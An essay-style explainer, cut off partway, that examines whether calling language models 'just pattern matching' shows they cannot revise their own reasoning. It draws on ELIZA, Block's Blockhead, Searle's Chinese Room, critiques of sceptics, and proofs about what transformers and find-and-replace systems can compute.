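# Is "just pattern matching" a limit on what language models can do? The case of reflection and rethinking

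## What "just pattern matching" and "reflection" mean

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It is the main component of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Critics often describe these systems as "just pattern matching". They mean that such a system may produce sentences that sound like second thoughts, but cannot notice its own mistakes or change its mind for a reason. Both "pattern matching" and "reflection" have more than one meaning. People have applied "pattern matching" to a 1966 program with a few dozen keywords and to today's largest neural networks. "Reflection" can mean a turn of phrase, the correction of a sum, or doubt about a moral principle.

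### How a language model writes

Training begins with a very large collection of text from websites, books, encyclopedias, academic articles and computer code. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's software, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly in favour of that token, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The network learns whatever grammar and arithmetic it has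 because those regularities help it predict the next token; nobody writes the rules into it.

A language model writes one token at a time. It takes in the user's question and produces probabilities for the next token. The software around it picks a token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text. The lengthened text becomes the input for the next step, so the model also reads what it has already written. When it writes the fifth line of a calculation, for example, a wrong figure in the second line is part of its input. The model cannot erase a token once it is written, so any revision has to happen in later tokens or inside the network before it produces the token.

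Many recent systems are trained further with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they receive a reward. Typically, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training reinforces the text the model wrote in attempts that reached the correct answer. Developers use this method to produce reasoning models, which write out a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. When the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't specify how to reach it. If rechecking a step tends to help, training will make rechecking more common, but it may also reinforce phrases that merely happened to appear in successful attempts.

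### Templates, retrieval and generalisation

The simplest kind of pattern matching uses a fixed template. The classic example is ELIZA, a program for typed conversation whose best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained one of its rules with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The first half of the rule is a template, `(0 YOU 0 ME)`, in which each 0 stands for any number of words. It splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The second half, `(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)`, gives the form of the reply, with 3 standing for the third part. The program then replies "What makes you think I hate you". It has no information about what "hate" means and would copy any other word in that position the same way. If the user leaves out "me", the template doesn't match and the program tries another. Keywords determine which templates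 it tries, and the largest keyword dictionary that Weizenbaum mentioned had about 50 entries.

ELIZA could even seem to think back over a conversation. In the exchange that Weizenbaum published, the user types "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the user's boyfriend, who had come up near the start. The program had found no keyword in "Bullies", so it printed a reworked version of an earlier sentence it had stored. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) ran the original code from Weizenbaum's archive with the 1966 script, and the program's rules reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

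In retrieval, by contrast, the system recognises a question and returns a stored answer. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that does only this. A very large team has written, in advance, a good reply to anything a judge might type, and the machine looks the reply up. It would talk like an adult, but philosophers mostly agree that it would not be intelligent. Millière and Buckner treat the worry that language models are Blockheads as a hypothesis to test, and they have reasons to take it seriously. Neural networks can memorise random labels for millions of examples, where there is no rule to learn. Lawsuits against OpenAI, including one from the New York Times, document its models reproducing long stretches of copyrighted text word for word. Because models can memorise, a high test score means little if the test questions were in the training text.

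Learned statistical generalisation is harder to picture. The model learns regularities that hold across many passages in its training text and applies them to new passages. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) illustrates this with English passages in which invented words replace most of the content words, but the word order, small grammatical words and endings such as "-ed" stay the same. Models recognised Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" when it was altered in this way, even with nearly every word blanked out, although this is an impressively flexible kind of retrieval.

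A later test used a sports report on the day ESPN published it, too late for the model's training text to include it. Given "in which he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced "in which he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", which is almost exactly the original. The model also recovered the one-year deal for $12 million. But it got plenty wrong, turning the Dolphins into the Eagles and a remark that the player had been underpaid into a claim about waivers. These mistakes are informative too, because they are the sort of thing that football reports contain.

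The evidence is limited, consisting mainly of worked examples and a rough similarity score for 150 other passages. The full results are still to come, and Agüera y Arcas works at Google, which makes Gemini. Football reports are repetitive, so the model did not have to generalise very far. But it had no copy of this report to look up, and retrieving a stored passage cannot explain even one success of this kind.

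Current language models therefore use learned generalisation, mixed with retrieval to a degree that varies by task. They differ from ELIZA because nobody wrote their responses as rules, but a network can still learn a habit as rigid as a template. For example, a model trained on thousands of worked solutions containing "wait, let me check" might insert the phrase by routine, and the phrase would then be no more evidence of thought than ELIZA's question about the boyfriend.

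### Who has used the label

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues about the risks of ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means random, in the sense of following probabilities. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning". Emily Bender, a linguist, told Tech Brew (2021) that the technology is at base "pattern recognition", and that the patterns come from the training data.

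The argument depends on a distinction between form and meaning. In a lecture, Bender (2024) defines form as the marks on a page, the bytes or the movements of the mouth, and meaning as the relationship between form and something outside language. Bender and colleagues argue that the training data contains only form, so the model has no access to meaning and no intention to communicate, and readers supply the sense themselves. Their paper appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and its examples are models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. More importantly, its argument is about meaning. Showing that a system does not know what its words refer to is not enough to show that it cannot find a mistake in its own multiplication.

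Two years later, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull used the label for something else. Their New York Times essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023) called ChatGPT and similar programs "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". They thought such an engine lacked explanation. In their example, it can describe an apple's fall and predict the next one, but it has no account of gravity from which to work out what would have happened otherwise. For them this bears directly on rethinking, because they hold that human thought proceeds by conjecture and "error correction", with criticism weeding out bad explanations. In their view, a system that cannot tell the possible from the impossible cannot criticise explanations in this way.

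Their evidence is too weak to justify their confidence. For example, they wrote that a program "may well" take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with sentences of similar shape. The sentence actually means that nobody can reason with John, but they reported no test of whether programs misread it. The essay still reached the wider public as a claim about what machines may never do. On the day it was published, Fortune (2023) told readers that the technology might never be capable of the original and thoughtful discussions at which human brains excel.

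Researchers who test reasoning use the label more narrowly, to explain a particular kind of failure. When a model solves a familiar problem but fails after someone changes the numbers, the wording or the size of the puzzle, they conclude that it was matching the problem to examples rather than working it out. In this sense, "pattern matching" means generalisation that does not reach far enough, so it is a matter of degree and can be tested by experiment. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas cite Shojaee and colleagues (2025) as an example of the claim that models are merely pattern matching, and object that arguments of this type tend to equate thinking with running a procedure whose answers are provably correct. They still use the label, but without the "merely", and regard pattern matching as an ingredient of intelligence.

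### What people call reflection

Suppose a reasoning model has to multiply 17 by 24. It splits the problem into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, writes "340 + 58 = 398", and then corrects the mistake: "Wait, let me check that. 17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408."

The words "wait, let me check that" are reflection text, meaning wording that looks like rethinking, whether or not it changes anything. They would still be reflection text if the model had then written "340 + 58 = 398" a second time.

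Detecting an error is different from announcing one. To detect the error, something in the system has to respond to the fact that 58 is wrong. This can happen without any announcement, and a model can also announce a problem where there is none. A model might also detect an error but fail to repair it, for example by writing that 17 × 4 cannot be 58 and then replacing 58 with 64. Repair can happen without detection too, as when a student does a sum twice and hands in the second answer without finding out what was wrong with the first. If a person gives the model external feedback by telling it that 398 is wrong, the person has detected the error and the model does only the repair.

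The ability in dispute is reflective revision, which is a change to an answer, plan or view that happens because the system detected a fault in its own earlier reasoning. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether detecting a fault caused the change. Suppose the model writes "wait" after every sum, right or wrong, and then produces 408 because "17 × 24 = 408" appears somewhere in its training text. The transcript would be identical, including the correct answer, but no reflective revision would have taken place.

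The two cases differ in what the model would have done if the earlier line had been different. If it had already written 68, a model that revises for a reason would have had no reason to change the total. If the slip had been in 17 × 20, the model should have corrected that step instead. If a model writes "wait" by habit and recalls the answer, its correction would not depend on the earlier line in either of these ways. The definition covers only what the correction depends on, not whether the model feels anything like doubt while it checks.

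Arithmetic can be checked against a fixed standard, but reconsidering a goal or a value means questioning the standard itself. A model trying to make a program pass its tests might conclude partway that the tests are a poor measure of what the user needs, and pursue something else. Chomsky and colleagues have this kind of reflection in mind when they write that moral thinking includes subjecting one's own principles to criticism. To illustrate its absence, they use a conversation in which Watumull asks ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable for humans. ChatGPT summarises the usual arguments and says that, as an AI, it has no personal perspective. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they also complain that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could contribute on controversial subjects. It might have refused to take sides because it couldn't weigh principles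 or because it was trained not to take sides, and we can't tell which from one conversation.

The disputed inference is that language models only match patterns and therefore cannot carry out reflective revision. Chomsky and colleagues come close to making it, though not in those words. The inference needs a further premise to connect how the models work with what they cannot do. Which premise would suffice depends on whether "match patterns" refers to templates, retrieval or learned generalisation.

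## Does the conclusion follow? The philosophical arguments

### The inference in numbered steps

Written out in full, the disputed inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model only matches patterns.
2. Reflection is more than matching patterns, and nothing that only matches patterns can do it.
3. Therefore a language model cannot reflect.

The conclusion follows from the two premises as long as "matches patterns" means the same thing in both. The argument needs the second half of premise 2 because reflective revision could be more than a single act of pattern matching and still be built from many of them, just as a wall is more than a brick but can be built entirely from bricks. The critic therefore has to hold that no arrangement of pattern matching amounts to reflective revision.

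If "just pattern matching" means applying fixed templates, premise 1 is false, because language models don't run on a list of templates that somebody wrote. Premise 2 holds only for very simple rules, such as ELIZA's templates, which fit a true sentence and a false one equally well, so nothing in the program responds to a mistake. Casting out nines, an old classroom check on multiplication, is also a fixed procedure, but it can find mistakes. The pupil adds up the digits of each number until one digit is left. For 17 × 24, this gives 8 and 6. Their product is 48, which reduces to 12 and then to 3, so the right answer must also reduce to 3. The wrong answer 398 reduces to 20 and then to 2, so it fails the check.

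A short program that follows fixed rules could run this check on its own answers and recalculate after each failure. The check is crude (480 is also wrong, but it passes), and nobody would call the program thoughtful. Still, the program would change an answer because it had detected a fault, which is all that reflective revision requires.

If the phrase means retrieval, premise 2 is strong, since a system that copies out a stored correction has not found anything wrong. Premise 1 is again false as a general claim, partly because a model can be much smaller than its training text. According to Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text takes up between 4 and 15 terabytes, or 30 to 100 times as much, so the model can't have stored all of it. It can still have memorised particular passages, as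 Gilestro accepts. If it has memorised the corrected solution to a question, the argument holds for that question, and a correction is no evidence of revision.

If "pattern matching" means learned generalisation, premise 1 is true or nearly true, but premise 2 loses its support. In written text such as forum posts and worked solutions, a correction is more likely after a line that doesn't follow from the one above. For a network to apply this regularity to its own working, its internal state would have to differ between lines that follow and lines that don't. This would be error detection as well as pattern matching in the broad sense.

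Training can produce general procedures of this kind, at least in small networks. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Early in training, it had memorised the practice sums but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on new sums too because it had learned a general method, and it then lost the memorised answers. This result is evidence against the idea that a network trained on examples can only store them, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has a general method for checking its work, because this network learned only one task.

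No single meaning of "pattern matching" makes both premises clearly true. The argument is persuasive because readers shift between meanings, which philosophers call equivocation. In premise 1 they think of learned generalisation, which models do use, and in premise 2 they think of ELIZA or an answer key.

### What a low-level description leaves open

Critics sometimes defend premise 2 by describing the model at a lower level, saying that it only multiplies large tables of numbers or only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The critic takes a system that seems to have some capacity, describes its workings in plainer, less mental terms, and concludes from the description alone that the system lacks that capacity.

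The same reasoning would rule out human thought. A neuron fires when charged atoms called ions, mostly sodium and potassium, cross its membrane. On this reasoning, people cannot reflect, because brains "just" exchange ions and exchanging ions is not reflection. The description of the ions is correct but the conclusion is absurd, so the inference must be faulty. Millière and Buckner also use the example of a piano, which can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

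The parallel with the piano doesn't show that language models can reflect. A doorbell also works by a hammer striking metal, and it can't play a chord. What each can play depends on how its parts are organised, which the description "hammers striking things" leaves out.

To repair the argument, the critic would have to add the premise that a system of this description is inherently incapable of reflective revision. Evidence for that premise could be a mathematical proof that a next-token predictor cannot carry out the necessary computation, which the next section discusses. Otherwise the evidence has to come from trained models. Millière and Buckner argue that a model's architecture, size, training data and learning objective often don't settle what it can do, because much depends on what the network acquires in training. Researchers have to test its behaviour and examine its internal workings.

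Goldstein and Levinstein apply similar reasoning to the "stochastic parrot" objection, which they take to be that a system trained only to predict words cannot represent the world. They give four replies:

- The objection proves too much, since people also learn from statistical patterns.
- Representing the world may be a good way to predict words. A network that has to continue a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics.
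- Models have abilities that nobody trained directly, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.
- Researchers have found structured representations inside trained networks.

These replies are not equally good. The physics example shows that representing the world would be useful, but not that training leads models to do it. Writing computer code is a strange example of an untrained ability, given how much code there is in the text that models learn from.

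The evidence from inside networks is better. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the network's activity contained information about the board. However, Goldstein and Levinstein also cite later work suggesting that the network chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few principles. To revise a move, the network would also have to compare the move with its representation of the board and respond to a mismatch.

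Another low-level description seems more relevant to changing one's mind. A model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its holder can change it in response to strong contrary evidence. If a model can't learn anything after training, it seems to follow that it has no beliefs to change. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models adapt within a conversation, because their internal activity changes as the text grows even though their weights do not. Fixed weights therefore don't prevent a model from adapting, but adapting to examples or corrections a user has typed is a response to outside information. A model that could do this might still be unable to find a fault by itself.

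### When behaviour misleads

If a description of a model's parts doesn't settle the question, its behaviour alone may not settle it either. The classic argument for this is Blockhead, Ned Block's look-up machine. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981) defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. This view implies that two systems could agree in everything they do, and in everything they would have done if asked something else, while only one of them was intelligent.

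In the Blockhead example, programmers store every possible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour, in which one party always replies sensibly. Each conversation is stored as a single string of text. At every turn, the machine finds a string that begins with exactly the conversation so far and prints the next remark in it.

Some of the stored conversations would contain a wrong sum followed by a correction. The machine would print both without noticing the error, which the programmers had noticed when they wrote the conversation. It would even pass a test in which someone altered the faulty line to see whether the correction changed, because the list would also contain the altered conversation with a suitable correction. So even a complete record of how a system's corrections depend on its earlier lines could not logically rule out that the system is a lookup table.

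However, nobody could build the table. If there were only ten sensible ways to continue a conversation at each of 100 steps, the table would need 10^100 strings, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Gilestro concludes that any system that can be built and that passes a rigorous enough test must be doing something more interesting than look-up. The table's size doesn't refute Block's point about what intelligence is, but it does rule out a complete table as an explanation of how a real model corrects itself.

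A partial table is a more realistic worry, because it might happen to cover the questions that testers ask. Teachers have the same problem with students who memorise answers. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that Alan Turing, who proposed judging machines by conversation in 1950, compared his test to an oral examination. The examiner wants to know whether the student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Follow-up questions work because no student has memorised an answer to all of them. Rapaport contrasts this aggressive probing, a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with friendly conversation, which is much easier for a machine to pass. ELIZA did well in friendly conversation. Block recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked her boss to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

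Psychologism also doesn't require that an intelligent system work as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this difference that they aren't intelligent. A critic who appeals to Block therefore has to say what is wrong with the particular process inside a language model, other than that it is unlike a brain's.

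### Following rules without understanding

John Searle's Chinese Room argument goes further, because it is meant to apply to every program, including ones nobody has written yet. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to software that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story stormed out of a restaurant without paying for a burnt hamburger, the software could answer that he had not eaten it, even though this was not stated in the story.

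Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer programmed to answer the questions does, Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the story either, and that running a program is never enough for understanding.

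The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and follow it in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word. Gilestro sides with the systems reply, arguing that people understand things although no single neuron does, but he doesn't address Searle's point about memorising the rules. Philosophers still disagree about whether the systems reply succeeds.

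We can answer the question about revision without settling whether Searle's Chinese room understands. Suppose the symbols are numerals and the rulebook includes casting out nines, a check for arithmetic errors. The man reduces two rows of symbols to one shape each, sees that the shapes differ, and follows the rule for starting again. He has replaced a wrong answer because a check exposed it, without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers. Searle's scenario requires something like this, because he stipulates that the answers are indistinguishable from those of native speakers, who correct themselves.

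Searle might object to the word "detect". He says that we describe a thermostat as perceiving changes in temperature, or an automatic door as knowing when to open, only because we extend our own purposes to our tools. Perhaps a model detects errors only in that sense. But an automatic door still opens because someone is approaching and stays shut when nobody is. Reflective revision, as defined here, requires only that a change depend on a fault in the same way. If it also required understanding, anyone arguing from pattern matching would first have to show that models lack understanding, which is a separate dispute.

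The word "simulation" can cause similar confusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's broader conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. But when a program simulates a person correcting 398 to 408, the answer on the page does change, and the new one is right. Simulated arithmetic differs in this respect from a simulated storm, which gets nobody wet.

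### How far learned patterns reach

A third argument for a limit, unlike Block's and Searle's, implies that language models will make a particular kind of mistake. Its premise is that learned patterns work only within the training distribution, meaning the range of material and problem types that the training data represent. Finding an unfamiliar kind of mistake takes a model outside that range, so if the premise is right, models will not do it reliably.

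This argument is better than the original because it gives a reason for premise 2 that experiments can check. Its conclusion is also weaker. If the argument is right, a model might still reliably catch a wrong digit or a missing bracket, which are common errors in training text, but it would have trouble with errors that few people have made or written about.

Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence against it again comes from Othello. Every game starts with one of four moves. Researchers trained a network on games beginning with three of them, and it did equally well on games beginning with the fourth. The network therefore generalised to games it had never seen, though perhaps not very far. The four opening moves are mirror images or rotations of one another, so the same tactics apply in the games it hadn't seen.

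The result also shows that the hard part of the claim is saying where the edge of the distribution lies. This is easy for a network trained only on Othello, but for a chatbot trained on much of the internet, a critic can nearly always suppose that the training text included something similar to a test question. Gilestro considers it ordinary good practice to check for overlap between test questions and the training text, or to write new questions after training has finished. He objects to dismissing every success on the grounds that the model might have seen something like it, because no result could then count against the critic. The claim about the training distribution can be tested only if the critic names the unfamiliar problems before seeing how the model does on them. A later section covers such experiments.

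### What would change a sceptic's mind

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London whose laboratory studies insect cognition, thinks that many critics of AI never make such a commitment. He describes a "mimicry trap" in which an observer is already convinced that some kind of being cannot have a certain capacity. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else, the observer reclassifies it as imitation to protect that conviction.

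One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poetry was so accomplished that printers refused to believe she had written it. In 1772 a committee of eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the structure of the error, because nothing in a debate about software is comparable to the wrongs done to enslaved people. He finds the same structure in the long refusal to accept that crows and bees can behave flexibly.

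He offers seven tests for the trap. In the table, the questions are his, in paraphrase, and the examples apply them to revision.

| Test | Question for the sceptic | A reply about revision that would raise suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | "No experiment could show a model correcting itself for a reason." |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality one that nobody could observe? | "It found the mistake and fixed it, but without real reflection." |
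| Ontological precedence | Does the conclusion follow simply from what the thing is? | "It is a program, so it can't have noticed." |
| Consistency | Would you hold people to the same standard? | "It missed an error, so it never checks anything." |
| Goal-post | Did the criterion change once a system had met it? | "Finding planted errors doesn't count any more." |
| Mechanism | Do you object to how it works rather than to what it does? | "It only predicts that 'wait' comes next." |
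| Contamination | Do you treat learning itself as a disqualification? | "It learned to check from textbooks." |

Gilestro considers failing any one of the tests for falsifiability, invisible absence or ontological precedence enough for a diagnosis. The other four tests matter only when a critic uses such moves wholesale, because any one objection of that type might be sound. He also condenses the tests into a challenge. If models kept improving until they matched or exceeded human experts on unfamiliar problems, and their internal representations became correspondingly richer, at what point would the sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? The sceptic has to answer with a test that someone could run, fix it in advance, and accept it as evidence for a person or an animal as well.

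The mechanism test needs care here because Block's machine shows that how a system produces its answers can matter, and reflective revision is partly defined by how a change comes about. One very good objection to mechanism is that the model writes "wait" after every sum, right or wrong. Gilestro leaves room for such objections, since he wants evidence about internal workings to count alongside behaviour. A critic who objects to the mechanism should say which mechanism and how to find out whether the model uses it.

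He also judges one of his cases too quickly. He calls Chomsky and colleagues' essay a trap because it fails all three of the tests where one failure is enough, and he says they don't claim any specific failure in what models write. But they suggest that a program might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to", and that prediction could turn out wrong, even if their wider argument doesn't depend on it.

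His case against invisible qualities can be put in one line of probability. Let R be the claim that a system has "real" reflection over and above everything it does, and let D be all the evidence anyone could collect about its behaviour and its insides. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives

P(R | D) / P(not R | D) = [P(D | R) / P(D | not R)] × [P(R) / P(not R)]

If real reflection makes no difference to the evidence, then D is equally probable with or without it, and the fraction in the first pair of square brackets equals 1. The evidence then leaves the odds unchanged, so anyone who starts out sure that models lack real reflection will remain equally sure, whatever the experimental results are.

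Searle answers that the man in the room can tell he understands English and not Chinese, even if nobody outside can, so the missing understanding makes a difference to him. That may be a good reason to keep talking about understanding. It doesn't help a critic who claims that models fail to correct their mistakes, because other people can observe whether models correct them.

Gilestro accepts many sceptical objections as legitimate. A critic may argue that a model's words lack a connection to perception and action, that meaning requires a body or a part in social practices such as promising, or that training on human discourse produces a simulator of discourse rather than a participant in it. A critic may also doubt that the model has goals of its own, or that benchmarks measure what their designers intended. The objection most relevant to revision is that speakers can recognise a standard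 of correctness as a standard and revise it, whereas a model may only produce text that conforms to it. Gilestro regards that question as open and lists self-correction among the things relevant to it.

Gilestro's main target is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who since 2023 has described AI as "agency without intelligence". In Floridi's view, as Gilestro presents it, a language model can process text very successfully, often indistinguishably from a person, "while lacking any intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability". On this view, intelligence requires working with meanings, and a language model works statistically on the form of texts. People who find understanding in its output are experiencing "semantic pareidolia", like seeing a face in a cloud. Gilestro objects that once we accept these two premises, no observation of a model could change the conclusion that it lacks intelligence.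 He thinks the argument is circular unless Floridi can defend the premise about form with criteria that a model could conceivably fail to fit.

Floridi's position is more defensible than this makes it sound. The conclusion of any valid argument follows from its premises, so that is not a flaw in itself. The premise about form also has some independent support, since Bender and colleagues reached a similar view by considering what the training data contains. There is also a practical case for a phrase that lets people acknowledge what these systems achieve without assuming that they have minds. Gilestro's better objection is that Floridi kept the same verdict after later models overcame several of the failures he had cited as evidence. Floridi's 2023 paper had listed failures at simple mathematics and in Turing's test.

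Even if Floridi is entirely right, his view doesn't support the inference that language models can't reflect because they only match patterns. He grants that a model's output is often indistinguishable from a person's, and people's output includes corrections. A system could have agency without intelligence and still correct its own arithmetic.

Defenders of models should also say what evidence would show them wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that when models fail, the relevant representations may be "in some sense present" but extremely complex and sensitive to context. This could be true in particular cases, but if defenders said it of every failure, no failure could count against their view, just as no success can count against a sceptic who says models lack some undetectable essence. Gilestro asks which failures should lead us to think less of a model's abilities, but he doesn't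 name any. He attributes the well-known miscounting of the letter r in "strawberry" partly to tokens, which hide the individual letters. That explanation is respectable because it can be tested. If models still miscounted with the letters spaced out, tokens would not be the only cause.

Both sides can say in advance what evidence about revision would count against them. The claim that models revise for a reason would be weaker if models abandoned correct lines as readily as wrong ones, if their corrections disappeared whenever they could not have recalled the answer, or if researchers found nothing inside the model that responded to the error. The opposite results would weaken the sceptic's case. Each of these tests meets Gilestro's conditions, and a teacher could try the first two on a student.

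### Revising, understanding and being conscious

Someone who says "It can't really reflect" may be denying that a model revises, that it understands what it revises, or that it is conscious while doing so. Experiments on revision directly test only the first claim. They compare what a model does after a correct line with what it does after a wrong one, so the results could show that a sceptic who predicts no difference is mistaken.

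Whether they bear on understanding depends on what one means by understanding. If it means what a system can do, including noticing when its own explanation fails, then successful revision is some evidence of understanding and repeated failure is evidence against it. On Searle's account, neither is evidence either way, because he grants the room perfect performance from the start. They bear even less on consciousness. The program that casts out nines corrects its answers, but few people would think it feels doubt. Gilestro explicitly sets consciousness aside, as does the definition of reflective revision.

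Reconsidering a value is harder to classify. An experiment could show that a model drops a faulty test of its program when it encounters a reason to, and otherwise keeps it. A sceptic about norms might accept this result and still deny that the model recognised the test as a bad standard. To make that denial testable, the sceptic would have to say how a model that did recognise this would behave differently.

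## What mathematics says a next-word predictor can compute

No known theorem shows that next-token predictors cannot do the computation needed for revision. There are proven limits on what a model can compute before it writes its next token, but it can compute more when it can write down intermediate steps and read them back.

### Find-and-replace rules that can run any program

The most literal kind of pattern matching is find and replace. In 1951 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Markov Jr. described a way of computing that uses only this. It is now called a Markov algorithm or normal algorithm. It has a list of rules in a fixed order, each with a pattern and a replacement. At every step it takes the first rule whose pattern occurs in the text, replaces the leftmost occurrence, and goes back to the top of the list. It stops when no pattern occurs, or after applying a rule marked as final.

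Three rules are enough to convert a binary number into a row of strokes:

1. `|0` → `0||`
2. `1` → `0|`
3. `0` → nothing

Binary 101 is five (one four, no twos and one unit). The rules rewrite it in eight steps:

```
101
0|01        the first 1 becomes a zero and a stroke
00||1       the stroke passes a zero and doubles
00||0|      the last 1 becomes a zero and a stroke
00|0|||     a stroke passes a zero and doubles
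000|||||    another stroke does the same
00|||||     the zeros disappear one by one
0|||||
|||||
```

The doubling works because a binary 1 is worth twice as much for each place further to the left. The stroke from the first 1 passes two zeros, so it becomes two strokes and then four, and the last 1 adds one more. The order of the rules also matters. If the rule that deletes zeros came first, 101 would lose its zeros before any stroke could double, and the procedure would end with two strokes, one for each 1.

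With a suitable list of rules, a Markov algorithm can compute anything that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, a device that follows a fixed table of instructions to read and write one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. Given enough time, it can run any computer program, including the one that checks its sums by casting out nines and any other checking procedure a programmer could write. A Markov algorithm can therefore revise an answer, even though it only does literal find and replace.

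A single replacement does very little. The computing power comes from running replacements in a loop, where each one works on the result of the last, and from the text, which serves as a memory that can grow as long as the calculation requires. A language model's loop works the same way, with its output as the memory.

### A language model as a rule follower

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, made this comparison exact. An autoregressive model generates text in such a loop. They used a Lag system, a relative of Markov's algorithm. A Lag system reads the first few symbols of a string, adds one or more symbols to the end, and deletes the first symbol. The string works like a queue, so symbols added at the end later reach the front, where the system reads them.

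A Lag system that looks at only two symbols at a time can provably simulate any Turing machine. Such a system is just a table of rules, with no neural network, and is about the crudest language model there is. The proof requires that the string can grow. If every step deletes one symbol and adds one, the string stays the same length, and no table of any size can simulate every Turing machine.

To show that a real model could serve as the table, they started from a very small universal Turing machine, one that can imitate any other Turing machine. Its Lag system has 2,027 rules. They put all the rules in a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, then showed the model the left-hand side of each rule in turn and confirmed that it gave the right output every time. They concluded that the model is already a general-purpose computer.

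This depends on several assumptions. The model must always choose its most probable token, so that the same input always gives the same output. The string must have no maximum length. Software outside the model must move a two-symbol window along the string and add each output to the far end, whereas a chatbot continues from the last thing it read. Sixteen of the rules require two output symbols, which makes the string grow. The method is also very slow. By the proof's formula, moving the Turing machine's head one place to the right takes 980,400 steps when the string has 100 symbols.

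The result is very weak evidence of how well Gemini reasons, because at each step the model only looks up a rule in its prompt, and the loop handles the rest of the computation. Schuurmans and colleagues conjecture that an untrained language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer, although they haven't been able to prove it. If they are right, universality is no evidence of thought. But universality does refute the claim that predicting one token at a time makes a system inherently unable to carry out a check.

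### What fits into one pass

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network with a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the text, and a small network then processes each position separately. The model runs through the stack once to produce each token. Developers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so the number is the same for a ten-word question and a ten-thousand-word one.

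Theorists compare what such a network can do in one pass with what circuits in a class called TC0 can do. These circuits are built from AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, where a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs, and longer problems can use more gates but not more layers. The circuits are like an office with unlimited staff that has to finish every job in 50 rounds. The staff can divide up the work of counting a million votes, but extra staff help much less when each step needs the result of the one before, as in tracking the positions of five cups that are rearranged many times.

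*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. Those proofs allow the precision of the network's numbers to increase slowly with the length of the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that with fixed precision, which is closer to how real models run, the transformer is limited to a smaller class of problems, those solvable by the same kind of circuits without MAJORITY gates. These limits hold for any weights, so more training could not remove them.

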